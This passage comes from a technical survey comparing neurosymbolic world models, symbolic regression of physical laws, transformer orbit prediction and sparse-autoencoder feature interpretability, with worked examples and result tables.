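One version of the model received the correct properties for every state visited in training, and another received them only in certain places. Without any further learning, a planner used each version to find a route to the new goal by trying out sequences of actions in it. For comparison, the same planner also used a perfect simulator.

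| What the planner used | Success on new goals |
|---|---|
| Model with full labels | 75.6% |
| Model with partial labels | 69.6% |
| Perfect simulator | 79.3% |

Most of the failures probably come from the search, because the fully labelled model came close to the simulator and the planner failed about a fifth of the time even with perfect predictions. The search tried only 256 expansions per move and had trouble with distant goals. On the hardest task in the larger three-dimensional environment, each learned model failed all nine of its attempts.

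The experiment with partial labels shows that labels at possible goals can be enough. In the room environments, the labels covered the centre of each room or the area around it, including the future goal. In Sokoban, they covered states with every box on a training or test target. The experiment does not show that a user can choose a goal outside the labelled states.

Without property labels, the network can learn a reasoning shortcut. If the only reward in training is at (7, 7), the network must distinguish that square from the others, but it can assign the others any coordinates. A user who then asked for (2, 3) might send the agent to a different square. Tamassia and colleagues therefore did not use this version for planning.

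The planning test could not include DreamerV3 because it has no reward rule to replace. In a separate comparison, each system trained a new policy for the new goal inside its own model, without acting in the test environment. The fully labelled model adapted quickly in all five environments, and the partially labelled model struggled only in the larger three-dimensional environment. DreamerV3 had to learn its new reward from old experience that the researchers had relabelled. It succeeded only in the smaller flat grid, and only when its entire world model could be updated.

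The labelled models had the correct properties and the exact reward rule, which DreamerV3 lacked. DreamerV3 had also failed to learn the original task reliably in the larger flat grid and in Sokoban, so transfer explains only part of its problems there. The version without property labels is a fairer comparison. It also learned from relabelled experience, and it adapted in four of the five environments, which suggests that passing the reward through a few properties helps even when their names are unreliable. These results come from three training runs per system.

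### Goals outside the vocabulary

A user can only ask for goals that the named properties can express. In the room environments, these properties are the agent's two coordinates, so a user can ask for "reach the bottom-left room" but not "reach it facing north". The internal state probably does contain the direction, since the agent needs it to choose its next move, but a reward rule can't refer to direction because it isn't a named property.

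In Sokoban, the list contains only the positions of the boxes, so a user cannot ask the player to finish in a particular corner. Somebody would have to add the player's position to the list and train the network to predict it. Tamassia and colleagues describe this limit but did not test what adding a property would take. A purely neural model has no such list and could learn either goal, but it would need examples of the reward and some further training.

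### Writing all the rules and learning only the concepts

Concept-Grounded World Models, which Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models*, introduced in October 2026, rely much more heavily on written rules. People supply complete rules for how the world changes, for example:

> IF the agent is at (1, 2) AND moves right AND there is no wall at (1, 3), THEN the agent is at (1, 3) next.

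The network learns only to recognise which objects are in which squares.

| | Tamassia and colleagues | Andreoni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People write | the property names and the reward rule | the concept names, all the rules of the world and the goal |
| The system learns | how the world changes and how to recognise properties | how to recognise concepts |
| Labels for the concepts | in all or some states | none, only up to three yes-or-no facts about each game |
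| People can change without retraining | the goal | the goal and the rules of the world |

The main test uses a grid with two rooms and a door between them. The agent has to open the door by pressing a button, avoid lava and reach a goal. The labels record only whether the agent reached the goal, stepped on lava or opened the door during a game. The rules supply the remaining information. For example, if the agent tries to move right but stays where it was, and the square to its right is not the door, that square must be a wall.

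An if-then rule is true whenever its condition is false, so the network could satisfy such a rule without learning anything, by never recognising the agent. Andreoni and colleagues prevented this by letting the rule change what the network outputs for the wall but not for the agent. With this safeguard, the concept score was 100 out of 100 after training on 3,200 games and 98 after training on 50. Without it, the score after 3,200 games was 25.

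These results are much better than those for digit sums, probably for two reasons. The rules cover every move in a game and leave far fewer possible meanings than a single sum does. The network also looks at each square separately, so it cannot mix up information from different squares. But good rules were not enough by themselves. Andreoni and colleagues adapted an existing neurosymbolic system that used the same rules and labels but a different training method, and it scored only 78.

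The system plans the whole route from the first picture of a game and the rules. The table shows its success rate on the original game and two variations, all with the same trained network.

| Test | What changed | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Original game | nothing | 96.3% |
| Dense lava | 18 squares of lava instead of 6 | 88.4% |
| Periodic door | the door keeps opening and closing, and can crush the agent | 94.9% |

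For the periodic door, the researchers replaced the written rules and left the network unchanged. LeWorldModel, a neural world model they used for comparison, reached the goal in only 7.2% of these games, and rarely when the lava was dense.

LeWorldModel had the advantages of a reward signal at every step, about four times as many training steps, and a new image after every five moves. But it had no way to detect that the door now worked differently, whereas the other system received the exact new rules. The gap for the periodic door therefore measures the value of being able to edit a model, not how well either system could learn about a new kind of door. LeWorldModel also performed poorly before anything changed, solving only 37.8% of games in a version with the button and the door but no lava, even though it had trained on that version.

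The learned model had more trouble predicting ahead than recognising objects. Andreoni and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read the concepts from the model's learned features, and it found them all in the current picture. After 40 imagined moves, the classifier's score for the agent and the door had fallen from 100 to 86, or to 57 when the model had trained on only 50 games. Small errors build up when a network repeatedly predicts from its own predictions. Exact rules avoid this because they give the right result however many times the system applies them.

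That advantage depends on having exact rules. The method assumes that people know all the rules, that nothing happens by chance, and that one picture shows everything that matters. A new kind of object would need a new concept, new rules and more training. The tests changed only the layout and the door's behaviour, so it is unknown whether the network would still recognise a button painted green.

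## Equations and rules extracted from scientific data

Andreoni and colleagues could write complete rules for their grid world because they knew how it worked, but scientists often have measurements and no rules. Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits such data. Ordinary regression adjusts the numbers in a formula someone has already chosen, whereas symbolic regression also has to find the form of the formula.

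A typical symbolic regression program begins with random combinations of variables, constants and operators such as + and ÷. It keeps the ones that are short and fit the data well, alters and recombines them, and repeats. The search grows exponentially with the number of variables and operators. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) gave one such program, Eureqa, the raw data for six bodies that attract each other. It returned meaningless formulas that fitted badly. They instead trained a neural network first and then searched for formulas that reproduce its parts.

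### A network with a place for forces

Cranmer and colleagues used a graph network, which treats each body as a node and predicts its acceleration in three steps:

1. For every pair of bodies, a small network takes the properties of both and produces a list of numbers called a message.
2. The graph network adds up all the messages sent to each body.
3. A second small network turns this sum, along with the body's own properties, into an acceleration.

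Newtonian mechanics has the same structure, because the bodies in each pair exert forces on each other, and the total force on a body divided by its mass gives its acceleration. The structure also makes the search easier, because the formulas for the two small networks can be found separately. If each network has a billion candidate formulas, this means considering two billion formulas instead of 10¹⁸ combinations.

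A message could contain 100 numbers, although a force in a plane has only two components. In one version, the researchers therefore penalised the network for the size of its messages, which pushed most of the numbers towards zero. In another, they limited each message to as many numbers as the force has components.

Such short messages should represent forces if the network is accurate for any number of bodies. Step 3 then has to turn one neighbour's message into a force (ignoring mass), and the sum of several neighbours' messages into the sum of their forces. Only a linear function can do both, so each message must be the force itself, perhaps stretched or measured along different axes.

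The researchers tried to recover the formula in eight sets of simulations, covering four force laws in two and three dimensions:

| Messages | Formulas recovered |
|---|---|
| 100 numbers, no penalty | 0 of 8 |
| 100 numbers, with a penalty on size | 6 of 8 |
| Two or three numbers | 8 of 8 |

The networks without a penalty predicted accelerations about as well as the others, but their messages had almost no linear relationship to the forces. Accurate predictions therefore did not guarantee that the forces could be found in the network.

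### Recovering a force law

In one simulation, bodies in a plane attract each other with a force proportional to 1/r, where r is the distance between them. The horizontal and vertical parts of such a force are proportional to Δx/r² and Δy/r², where Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical distances. Eureqa searched for formulas that reproduce one number in the message and listed the best one at each level of complexity, which roughly counts the symbols in the formula. These are five of them, where m₂ is the mass of the body that exerts the pull:

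| Formula | Complexity | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| −34.8 Δx / r² | 8 | 31.17 |
| −15.6 m₂Δx / r² | 10 | 7.93 |
| (10.7 Δy − 15.5 m₂Δx) / r² | 14 | 2.48 |
| (4.59 m₂Δy − 15.5 m₂Δx) / r² | 16 | 0.47 |
| (4.55 m₂Δy − 15.5 m₂Δx) / r² − 0.238 | 18 | 0.42 |

Cranmer and colleagues choose the formula with the largest drop in log error per added unit of complexity. This drop is ln(2.48/0.47)/2, or about 0.83, from complexity 14 to 16, but only about 0.06 from 16 to 18, so they select the formula with complexity 16.

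The chosen formula has the right form for a 1/r force. If m₂ is 2 and the other body is 3 units across and 4 units up, r is 5 and the message is (36.7 − 93)/25 = −2.25. At twice the distance in the same direction, the message halves to −1.13. The mass of the body being pulled does not appear because dividing the force by that mass cancels it. The numbers 4.59 and −15.5 reflect only the arbitrary axis along which this network measured the pull, so they have no physical meaning of their own.

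### Predicting denser regions of dark matter

The researchers then tried a problem without a known formula. Dark matter, which makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe, gathers in clumps called halos. From a simulation with 215,854 halos, the network had to predict each halo's overdensity, which measures how much denser its surroundings are than average. Only one of the 100 numbers in its messages carried information, and the search produced this formula:

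overdensity = C₁ + e / (C₂ + C₃M), where e = Σ (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆dⱼ)^C₇)

M is the halo's own mass, Mⱼ is a neighbour's mass, dⱼ is the distance to that neighbour, and the C's are fitted constants. The formula's average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a simpler formula designed by hand.

To test transfer, Cranmer and colleagues hid the 20% of halos with an overdensity above 1. They trained a new network on the rest and extracted a formula from it, which had the same form. They then fitted its constants without using the hidden halos.

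| | Error on training halos | Error on hidden halos |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

The formula was less accurate on the training halos but much more accurate on the hidden ones. A simpler case shows how this can happen. Suppose the true relationship is y = x² and the training data cover x from 0 to 2. A flexible network can follow the curve almost perfectly in this range, but many common networks continue in a straight line beyond it. Symbolic regression might instead find y = 1.05x², which is 5% too high at every x except 0.

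| | True value | Network | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 2 (edge of training) | 4 | 4 | 4.2 |
| x = 4 (outside training) | 16 | 12 | 16.8 |

The formula does better at x = 4 because the relationship keeps the same form there. If y instead levelled off at 9, the network's 12 would be closer than the formula's 16.8. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) describes the benefit of a law as compression, since the law takes some space to store but makes new data less surprising. This benefit also depends on the law continuing to hold.

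The test with hidden halos is good evidence that this formula extends to denser regions better than this network, but much weaker evidence about formulas in general. The hidden halos came from the same simulation and followed the same physics, and the paper reports only one such split. It also does not report how the hand-designed formula or a smaller network did on the hidden halos. The formula's advantage could therefore come from having only seven adjustable constants, and another simple model might have had the same advantage.

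### What the symbols stand for

A person can calculate every prediction from the halo formula, and once the formula replaces the network, it describes those predictions faithfully. Its meaning is harder to state. The fitted value of C₇ is about 20, so a neighbour's influence is nearly constant up to a certain distance and then drops sharply. At twice that distance, a neighbour has less than a millionth of the influence of a close one of the same mass. In practice, the formula adds up the mass within a fixed radius, as the hand-designed formula does.

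The main difference is that a larger mass of the halo itself increases the effect of the neighbours in the hand-designed formula but reduces it in the new one. The formula does not show why. Cranmer and colleagues found some of the differences unclear and left a detailed interpretation for later work.

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) set out to recover both masses and a law from data. They trained a graph network on 30 years of data on the motion of the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. They gave the network no masses, and instead assigned each body one adjustable number. The network calculated an interaction for each pair of bodies, applied it in opposite directions to the two, added up the interactions on each body, and divided the total by that body's number.

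Symbolic regression on these interactions produced Newton's law of gravitation. When the researchers refitted the adjustable numbers using this formula, they closely matched the true masses. The formula also predicted the orbits more accurately than the network it came from.

The adjustable number in Lemos and colleagues' network means "mass" because they made the network divide by it, following Newton's second law. They also required interactions to be equal and opposite, which is his third law. The method therefore found the law of gravitation with these laws of motion already built in. Lemos and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that nobody can discover a theory without some assumptions. *Celestial Machine Learning* (2023), which recovers the elliptical orbit of Mars from historical tables, also guided the search in some experiments by transforming the angles beforehand or considering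 only orbital equations.

### Rules for choosing materials

If-then rules can transfer even when nobody has an exact formula. Cunnington, Neumann Barros Ferreira and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Learning for Material Discovery*, looked for porous crystals that capture carbon dioxide. Simulating how much a crystal captures is expensive, so their system, SyMDis, tries to find a good one with few simulations:

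1. It simulates a small random batch of crystals.
2. It labels the best 10% "excellent", the next 20% "good", the next 30% "moderate" and the rest "poor".
3. It learns rules that predict these labels from 15 properties, such as density and surface area.
4. It uses the rules to choose the next batch, starting with crystals predicted to be excellent, and repeats.

In a database of 19,379 crystals, 100 evaluations were enough to find one with 92.5% of the highest capacity. A leading optimisation method with a less readable model did about as well.

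The researchers then applied the final rules, unchanged, to other databases. They compared 200 crystals that the rules labelled excellent with 200 chosen at random, and repeated the comparison with rules from 20 separate searches.

| Rules learned on | Applied to | Better than random |
|---|---|---|
| ARABG (387 crystals) | BW20K (hypothetical structures) | 20 of 20 |
| CoRE2019 (9,525 crystals) | BW20K (hypothetical structures) | 18 of 20 |
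| BW20K (19,379 crystals) | CoRE2019 (experimental structures) | 16 of 20 |
| ARABG (387 crystals) | CoRE2019 (experimental structures) | 15 of 20 |

The rules transferred less reliably to experimental structures. Cunnington and colleagues suggest that some rules learned from hypothetical crystals do not hold for real ones. Real crystals may also be harder to rank. The tests cannot distinguish these explanations because they used only one experimental database as a target.

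The rules published for BW20K use the volume of the unit cell, the block that repeats to form the crystal. The researchers suggest that a larger cell may have more room for gas. Some rules also use surface area per gram, which earlier work had linked to carbon dioxide uptake. A chemist can read these conditions and check whether they make sense before relying on them. A large unit cell is not necessarily porous, so its volume may only be a proxy for the space available to gas, much as age was a proxy for growing bones in MYCIN's tetracycline rule. A rule that uses such a proxy could fail on crystals with large but dense cells.

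These tests show that the rules provide useful information about new databases, but not that they provide more than a neural network would, because they were compared only with random selection. The researchers argue that a black-box model is harder to transfer because the new database may lack some of its inputs, whereas a person can delete a condition from a rule. That advantage did not apply here, since all three databases had the same 15 properties.

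### A transformer that predicts orbits

Cranmer, Lemos and their colleagues built a component for forces into their networks before training. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether an ordinary transformer would learn Newton's mechanics just from predicting orbits. Kepler predicted planets' positions by describing their orbits as ellipses. Newton's laws explained the ellipses and also applied to many other problems, so a network that had learned those laws should learn related tasks more easily.

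The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own symbol, so the network predicted a planet's next position much as a language model predicts the next word. On new solar systems its R² was above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect score.

They then tested its inductive bias, meaning the kinds of patterns a learner tends to settle on when the data leave several possibilities open. In Newtonian mechanics, a planet's next position depends only on its current state, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The inductive bias probe tests whether the transformer relies on this state when it learns something new:

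1. The researchers create 100 small datasets. Each has 100 examples, labelled with a number calculated as a weighted sum of the parts of the state. The weights differ between datasets.
2. They fine-tune a separate copy of the transformer on each dataset, which means training it further on those examples.
3. The 100 resulting models label the same 2,000 new examples.
4. For each pair of examples, the researchers measure how far apart the labels are.
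5. They do the same for an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state.
6. They sort the pairs into 20 groups by how far apart the oracle's labels are, and check whether the transformer's labels follow the same pattern.

Suppose two planets have reached the same state by different routes. The oracle must give them the same label, say 3.0. If the transformer labels them 3.0 and 5.2, it is relying on something other than the state. In the actual test, the transformer often gave different labels to similar states and similar labels to different states.

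Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the transformer to predict gravitational force. For our solar system, they provided 1% of the true forces, and its predictions for the rest were poor. In a larger experiment, they fine-tuned it on 9,000 simulated systems and a few points from 1,000 others, then applied symbolic regression to its predictions. Five samples of predictions gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was

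F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)),

where m₁ is the planet's mass. This formula does not even mention distance. When the researchers applied the same procedure to an oracle that predicted forces from the most similar known states, it recovered Newton's law all five times. The search could therefore find the law when the predictions followed it.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it uses a different law for each sample. The five formulas are good evidence that its predictions did not follow Newton's law, but they may not describe what the transformer did instead. Symbolic regression returns its best formula even when no short formula fits well. Also, if the masses are in units of the Sun's mass, as the ranges in the paper suggest, the formula above is almost constant for every planet in the data.

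A poor result on the probe does not rule out useful transfer, either. The researchers also trained five types of network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. These networks often treated different boards alike when the boards allowed the same moves. Even so, this training helped every type of network on three new tasks. For example, the transformer's accuracy at judging which colour had more pieces rose from 75% to 96%. Networks that did better on the probe also tended to transfer better.

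*Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) reports a similar gap between performance and understanding in agents that control simple physical systems. Some agents earned high rewards although their world models predicted badly even a few steps ahead. When the researchers planned with one agent's world model alone, without its learned policy or its estimates of future reward, the agent's reward fell sharply on two of three tasks learned from images.

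### Attempts to recover the force

Two replies in 2026 dispute what the planetary result says about transformers. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the original training setup made Newton's law hard to learn, and they made three changes:

- They replaced the 7,000 bins with continuous coordinates. With bins, the network has to learn from scratch that neighbouring bins are close together in space, and it had learned this only roughly.
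- They added noise to the positions during training. Without it, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into its star or flew away.
- They limited the network to the two most recent positions instead of up to 100.

The third change matters because of how acceleration appears in the data. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

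If a planet moves along a line from 1.00 to 1.10 in one time step, it would reach 1.20 in the next if no force acted on it. If it reaches only 1.19, acceleration accounts for the 0.01 difference. A network that has only two positions cannot fit an ellipse to a long stretch of the orbit, so it must compute the acceleration.

Liu and colleagues tested this with a linear probe, which tries to calculate a quantity as a weighted sum of the network's activations:

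| Positions available | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network with 100 positions had learned something closer to Kepler's description, and it predicted distant future positions more accurately. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) reports a Kepler-like regularity in another network, where frequencies learned from simulated orbits followed Kepler's relation between an orbit's size and its period, with an exponent of −1.4991 instead of the exact −1.5.

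Liu and colleagues expect the Newtonian version to perform better in situations unlike its training data, but they did not test this. They also used an easier problem than Vafa and colleagues, because every simulated star pulled with the same strength. Two positions are enough to calculate a planet's velocity but not its star's mass, so this network could not have predicted orbits around stars of unknown and varying mass. The network also does not produce a formula, and finding the force in its activations required someone who already knew about forces to look for it.

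Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue instead that the original kind of transformer had learned something about forces but fine-tuning destroyed it. They repeated the orbital experiment and compared two ways of predicting force on 50 sets of unfamiliar systems. Predictions from a linear probe on the unchanged network had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, while fine-tuning the whole network gave a correlation of 0.05. A linear probe on the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the network had made the force easier to predict with a linear probe.

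Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it was. In a simulated supernova, the original network predicted poorly and a linear probe could not recover the energy, with an average error of 140%. Fine-tuning reduced the probe's error to 18%, apparently because it taught the network the energy during the test.

Internò and colleagues recovered a force law that is only partly Newtonian. Their best formula contains 0.1/r² plus a leftover term made of sines. A simpler candidate from the same search, 1/(1/r + 1.16), would make gravity stronger as planets moved further apart. They attribute the damage from fine-tuning to narrow data in which every star had the same mass. That criticism fits the experiment on our solar system, but it doesn't apply to the experiment that produced the five strange formulas because the stars' masses varied there.

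The replies also answer a different question from the original study. A linear probe shows that information about force is present in the activations, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network uses Newton's state when it learns a new task. If fine-tuning erases that information, it is of little use to someone who fine-tunes the network, but it could still help someone who leaves the network unchanged and trains only a linear readout.

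Neither reply shows that the network uses the force to predict orbits. To test that, researchers could change the part of the activations that encodes force and check whether the planet's predicted path curves more or less sharply, as Newton's law requires.

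## Features found inside trained networks

The researchers who found gravitational force inside a transformer already knew what to look for. Others extract features from a trained network first and then try to name them. This second approach offers the strongest argument for learned features. Nobody has to choose a vocabulary in advance, so there is no table that might omit the teeth of the key, and the same features can serve tasks that nobody had in mind during training.

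### Copying layers between image networks

People reused learned features long before they had good ways to name them. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, measured how well this works at different depths. They randomly split the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into halves A and B, and trained an eight-layer network on each. They then built new networks:

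1. Copy the first few layers of network A and freeze them.
2. Give the remaining layers random weights.
3. Train the remaining layers on B, and compare the result with the network that trained only on B.

As a control, they did the same with layers copied from network B. A change of task cannot explain any loss of accuracy in the control.

The first two layers transferred almost perfectly. The first mostly detects edges and patches of colour, which are useful for any photograph. Copying more layers reduced accuracy. With three to five copied layers, most of the drop also appeared in the control, because neighbouring layers had adapted to each other during the original training and the new upper layers could not relearn that fit. With six or seven, the control had nearly recovered, so most of the drop came from features specific to A's classes.

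Accuracy also fell more when the tasks were less similar. With seven copied layers, it fell by 8 percentage points when the halves were chosen at random, and by 25 when one half contained man-made things and the other natural ones. Features from a dissimilar task were still better than random features, which brought accuracy close to chance once they filled three layers.

When Yosinski and colleagues let the copied layers keep learning, the networks were on average 1.6% more accurate than those trained only on B. A control with the same amount of extra training did not show this gain, so the networks retained something from A through long retraining on about 645,000 new images. The experiment measures how much knowledge transferred, but it doesn't identify that knowledge because it copies whole layers.

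### Rewriting activations as a few active features

Naming smaller units is difficult because a single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more concepts than they have units by giving each concept a direction, meaning a pattern across many units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to recover these directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form:

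z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here x is the list of activations from one layer. The encoder turns it into z, which has one number for each feature in a large dictionary, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder adds up the directions of the active features to rebuild the activations as x̂. The first part of the loss penalises errors in x̂. The second adds up the values in z, which favours using few features, and λ sets the weight of this second part. For Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, Korznikov and colleagues used dictionaries of 73,728 features for 2,304 activations, with 80 to 320 active at a time.

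A toy example has two activations, x = (1.3, 1.6), three features, and no biases:

| Feature | Encoder weights | Value in z | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, −1) | 1.3 − 1.6 = −0.3, so 0 | (1, 0) |
| B | (−2, 1) | −2.6 + 1.6 = −1, so 0 | (0, 1) |
| C | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.78 + 1.28 = 2.06 | (0.6, 0.8) |

Only C is active, and the decoder returns 2.06 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (1.24, 1.65). The squared error is 0.0064. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.206 and the loss is about 0.21. Setting A to 1.3 and B to 1.6 would reproduce the activations exactly, but the penalty, and therefore the loss, would be 0.29. Training therefore favours using C alone, even though it leaves a small error. Many newer SAEs replace the penalty with a threshold or a fixed number of active features.

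### How a feature gets its name

A dictionary has too many features for people to label by hand. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva et al., 2025) describes the usual automatic method. A language model reads texts that strongly activate a feature alongside texts that do not, and names what the first group has in common. One feature was active on "Eastern Roman Empire", on a passage about Constantinople, and on French and Spanish phrases for the same empire, so it was named "Byzantine Empire". A language model then marks which other texts contain the concept, and the researchers score the name by checking whether the feature is active on those texts.

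Researchers can also test a feature's name by intervening on the feature. Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and increasing its value produced a chatbot that brought the bridge into every response. This is good evidence of what increasing the feature does in that model, but such effects do not always carry over to other settings. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) describes tests on Llama 3.1 in which the effects depended heavily on the layer, the size of the change and the context.

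Another way to test a feature's label is to write new text that fits it and see whether the feature activates. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two cases in which it did not. One feature was labeled "web development instructions", but it activated on the programming language Dart and not at all on text written to fit the label. Another had a label about third-person singular verbs, but it actually activated on the word "Hates" in film titles.

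Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs can get good average scores on the usual tests without finding most of the true features. They trained SAEs with either the encoder weights or the feature directions kept at or near their random starting values. These partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 for precise edits to the model's behaviour, compared with 0.72. In a separate test, they used artificial data with 3,200 known features. Four types of SAE each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most frequent, and the fourth recovered 43%.

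A dictionary can therefore contain many features with plausible names without being a list of the units the network uses, though this doesn't make the Golden Gate Bridge label wrong.

### The same features in another dictionary or model

Two SAEs trained on the same network often find different features, which is evidence against the idea that SAEs find the network's own units. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) found that fewer than 4% of features had a close match between SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, reports more overlap, but still often fewer than half of the features recur. These figures depend on how close two features must be to count as a match.

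Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that recur across SAEs carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the model's output. Unstable features mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text, but they are not simply noise, because different SAEs often divide the same small set of directions in different ways. A claim about a group of features may therefore hold in a new dictionary even when a claim about one member does not.

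Researchers can also train one dictionary for several models. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) did this for four language models from different developers, each with about a billion parameters. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but feature 500, for example, is meant to represent the same thing in all four. The shared dictionary reconstructed activations with 96.6% of the accuracy of separate SAEs.

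Labels carried over reasonably well between models. Labels that were clear in at least one of the four models had an average clarity score of 0.85 out of 1 across all four, although only 17% of the features had such a label. The researchers could also freeze the dictionary and add a new model by training only an encoder and decoder for it, so the existing labels applied to the new model too.

Training encouraged the models to select the same features, which explains some of this agreement. The models agreed less on what the features do, which the researchers did not train for. Scores for how a feature relates to the model's input and output correlated at only 0.52 and 0.48 between models. Two models can therefore have a feature that responds to the same texts but use it differently.

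### What fine-tuning changes

A dictionary often still works after the model is fine-tuned. *DLM-Scope* (2026) inserted SAEs trained on a base language model into its instruction-tuned version. They worked almost as well as SAEs trained on the tuned model, except at the deepest layer.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, used features to predict the effects of fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned a language model on 817 mathematics problems, 100 of its 28,672 SAE features accounted for a quarter of the total change. To predict which features would change, they put worked solutions in the model's prompt, without training it, and recorded which features shifted most. Of the 100 features they picked this way, 57 were among the 100 that fine-tuning changed most. They then measured how strongly examples from another subject, such as law or engineering, affected the predicted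 features. A large effect should mean that fine-tuning on mathematics will change the model's performance in that subject.

This score had a correlation above 0.7 with the actual change, while the models' raw activations predicted almost nothing. The method resembles Wu's use of a readable graph to predict transfer, but it was applied to a large language model and did not require knowing the structure of the new task. However, the test used only the subjects with the largest and smallest changes among the benchmark's 14, which tends to raise a correlation. The score also predicts only the size of a change. Performance fell in nearly every subject, by 9.8% in engineering and 0.2% in law for one model, so there was little positive transfer to predict. The method failed with reinforcement learning because the prompts did not reveal which features would change.

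### Classifiers on shifted data

A more demanding test is whether the features help with a task unrelated to interpretability. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained probes on a language model's activations to answer 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline made the front page. If SAE features correspond to real concepts, a probe that uses only a few of them should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

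Each SAE probe used the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between "yes" and "no" examples. The baselines used the raw activations, with five standard methods ranging from logistic regression to small neural networks. Because an SAE probe might win some comparisons by luck, the researchers tested whether adding SAE probes to the available methods improved test results when the method was chosen by its performance on validation data.

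Sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes did not improve results overall. With plenty of balanced data, they scored best on validation data for 14 of the 113 questions, but including them among the methods to choose from slightly lowered the average test score. They gave no meaningful overall benefit when training examples were few or mostly of one kind. They also did not improve on logistic regression in a direct comparison where some training labels were wrong.

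The researchers also tested eight datasets that differed from the training data, for example by being in another language. Logistic regression on the raw activations generally did better than the SAE probes. On one task, detecting the phrase "living room", a single feature scored 0.99 in English but 0.64 after translation into French, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The feature did not respond to the French phrase at all. Removing irrelevant features from the probe helped only a little on this task, so the main problem was that the relevant feature did not transfer.

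In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results on a task closer to practical use, in which probes had to detect whether a user wanted help with something harmful. The test set came from different sources and included new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. It also included harmless requests that contained harmful-looking text, such as a request to list synonyms for the text's key words.

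A linear probe on the raw activations scored 0.999 on this shifted test. Single SAE features did much worse and could not fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features fitted the training data and did well on new examples of the same kind, but they lost more accuracy on the shifted test than the linear probe did. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

Part of the reason is that SAEs discard information. A linear probe trained on the rebuilt activations x̂ instead of x lost 0.002 on familiar data but 0.048 on shifted data. Another reason may be that "harmful intent" doesn't correspond to any small group of features. The team decided to deprioritize SAE research, citing its own negative results and those of others.

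Research from 2026 suggests that some of these problems can be reduced. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) attributes failures on new combinations of familiar concepts to the encoder. For instance, if A and C both have the value 1 in the toy example, the activations are (1, 0) + (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, 0.8). The encoder should return 1 for each, but it returns 0.8 for A and 1.6 for C, because its weights work when C is active alone but not when A and C are active together. Sparse coding avoids this by searching for the best small set of features for each input instead of applying one fixed formula, but it needs more computation per input.

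*Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) attributes poor transfer to shortcuts in SAE training. Its modified training improved SAE probes on eight shifted datasets compared with ordinary SAEs, which are a weaker baseline than the linear probe. The clearest positive result comes from *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026), which uses an SAE to constrain the fine-tuning of image models. On one large model, this method had the second-highest average accuracy of those compared on shifted versions of ImageNet. These results do little to weaken the original negative finding, which was about classifying from a few SAE features.

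### Why a label fits one dataset and fails on another

A label, written by a language model, summarises the texts that activated a feature most strongly in one collection. If nearly all of those texts were in English, "mentions of living rooms" and "the English phrase *living room*" fit equally well, and the texts provide no evidence for the narrower one. The label can also name the wrong shared element. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that separated places in Italy from places elsewhere with a score of 0.989, but its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

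Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, designed a controlled test using Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. Software can convert one script into the other exactly, without changing the words or their meaning. Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and both Serbian scripts. The test used features of the language model Gemma-3-27B that responded to both the English sentence and a reworded Russian version, and whose labels described content rather than language or style. The table shows how often these features failed to respond to other versions of the same sentence.

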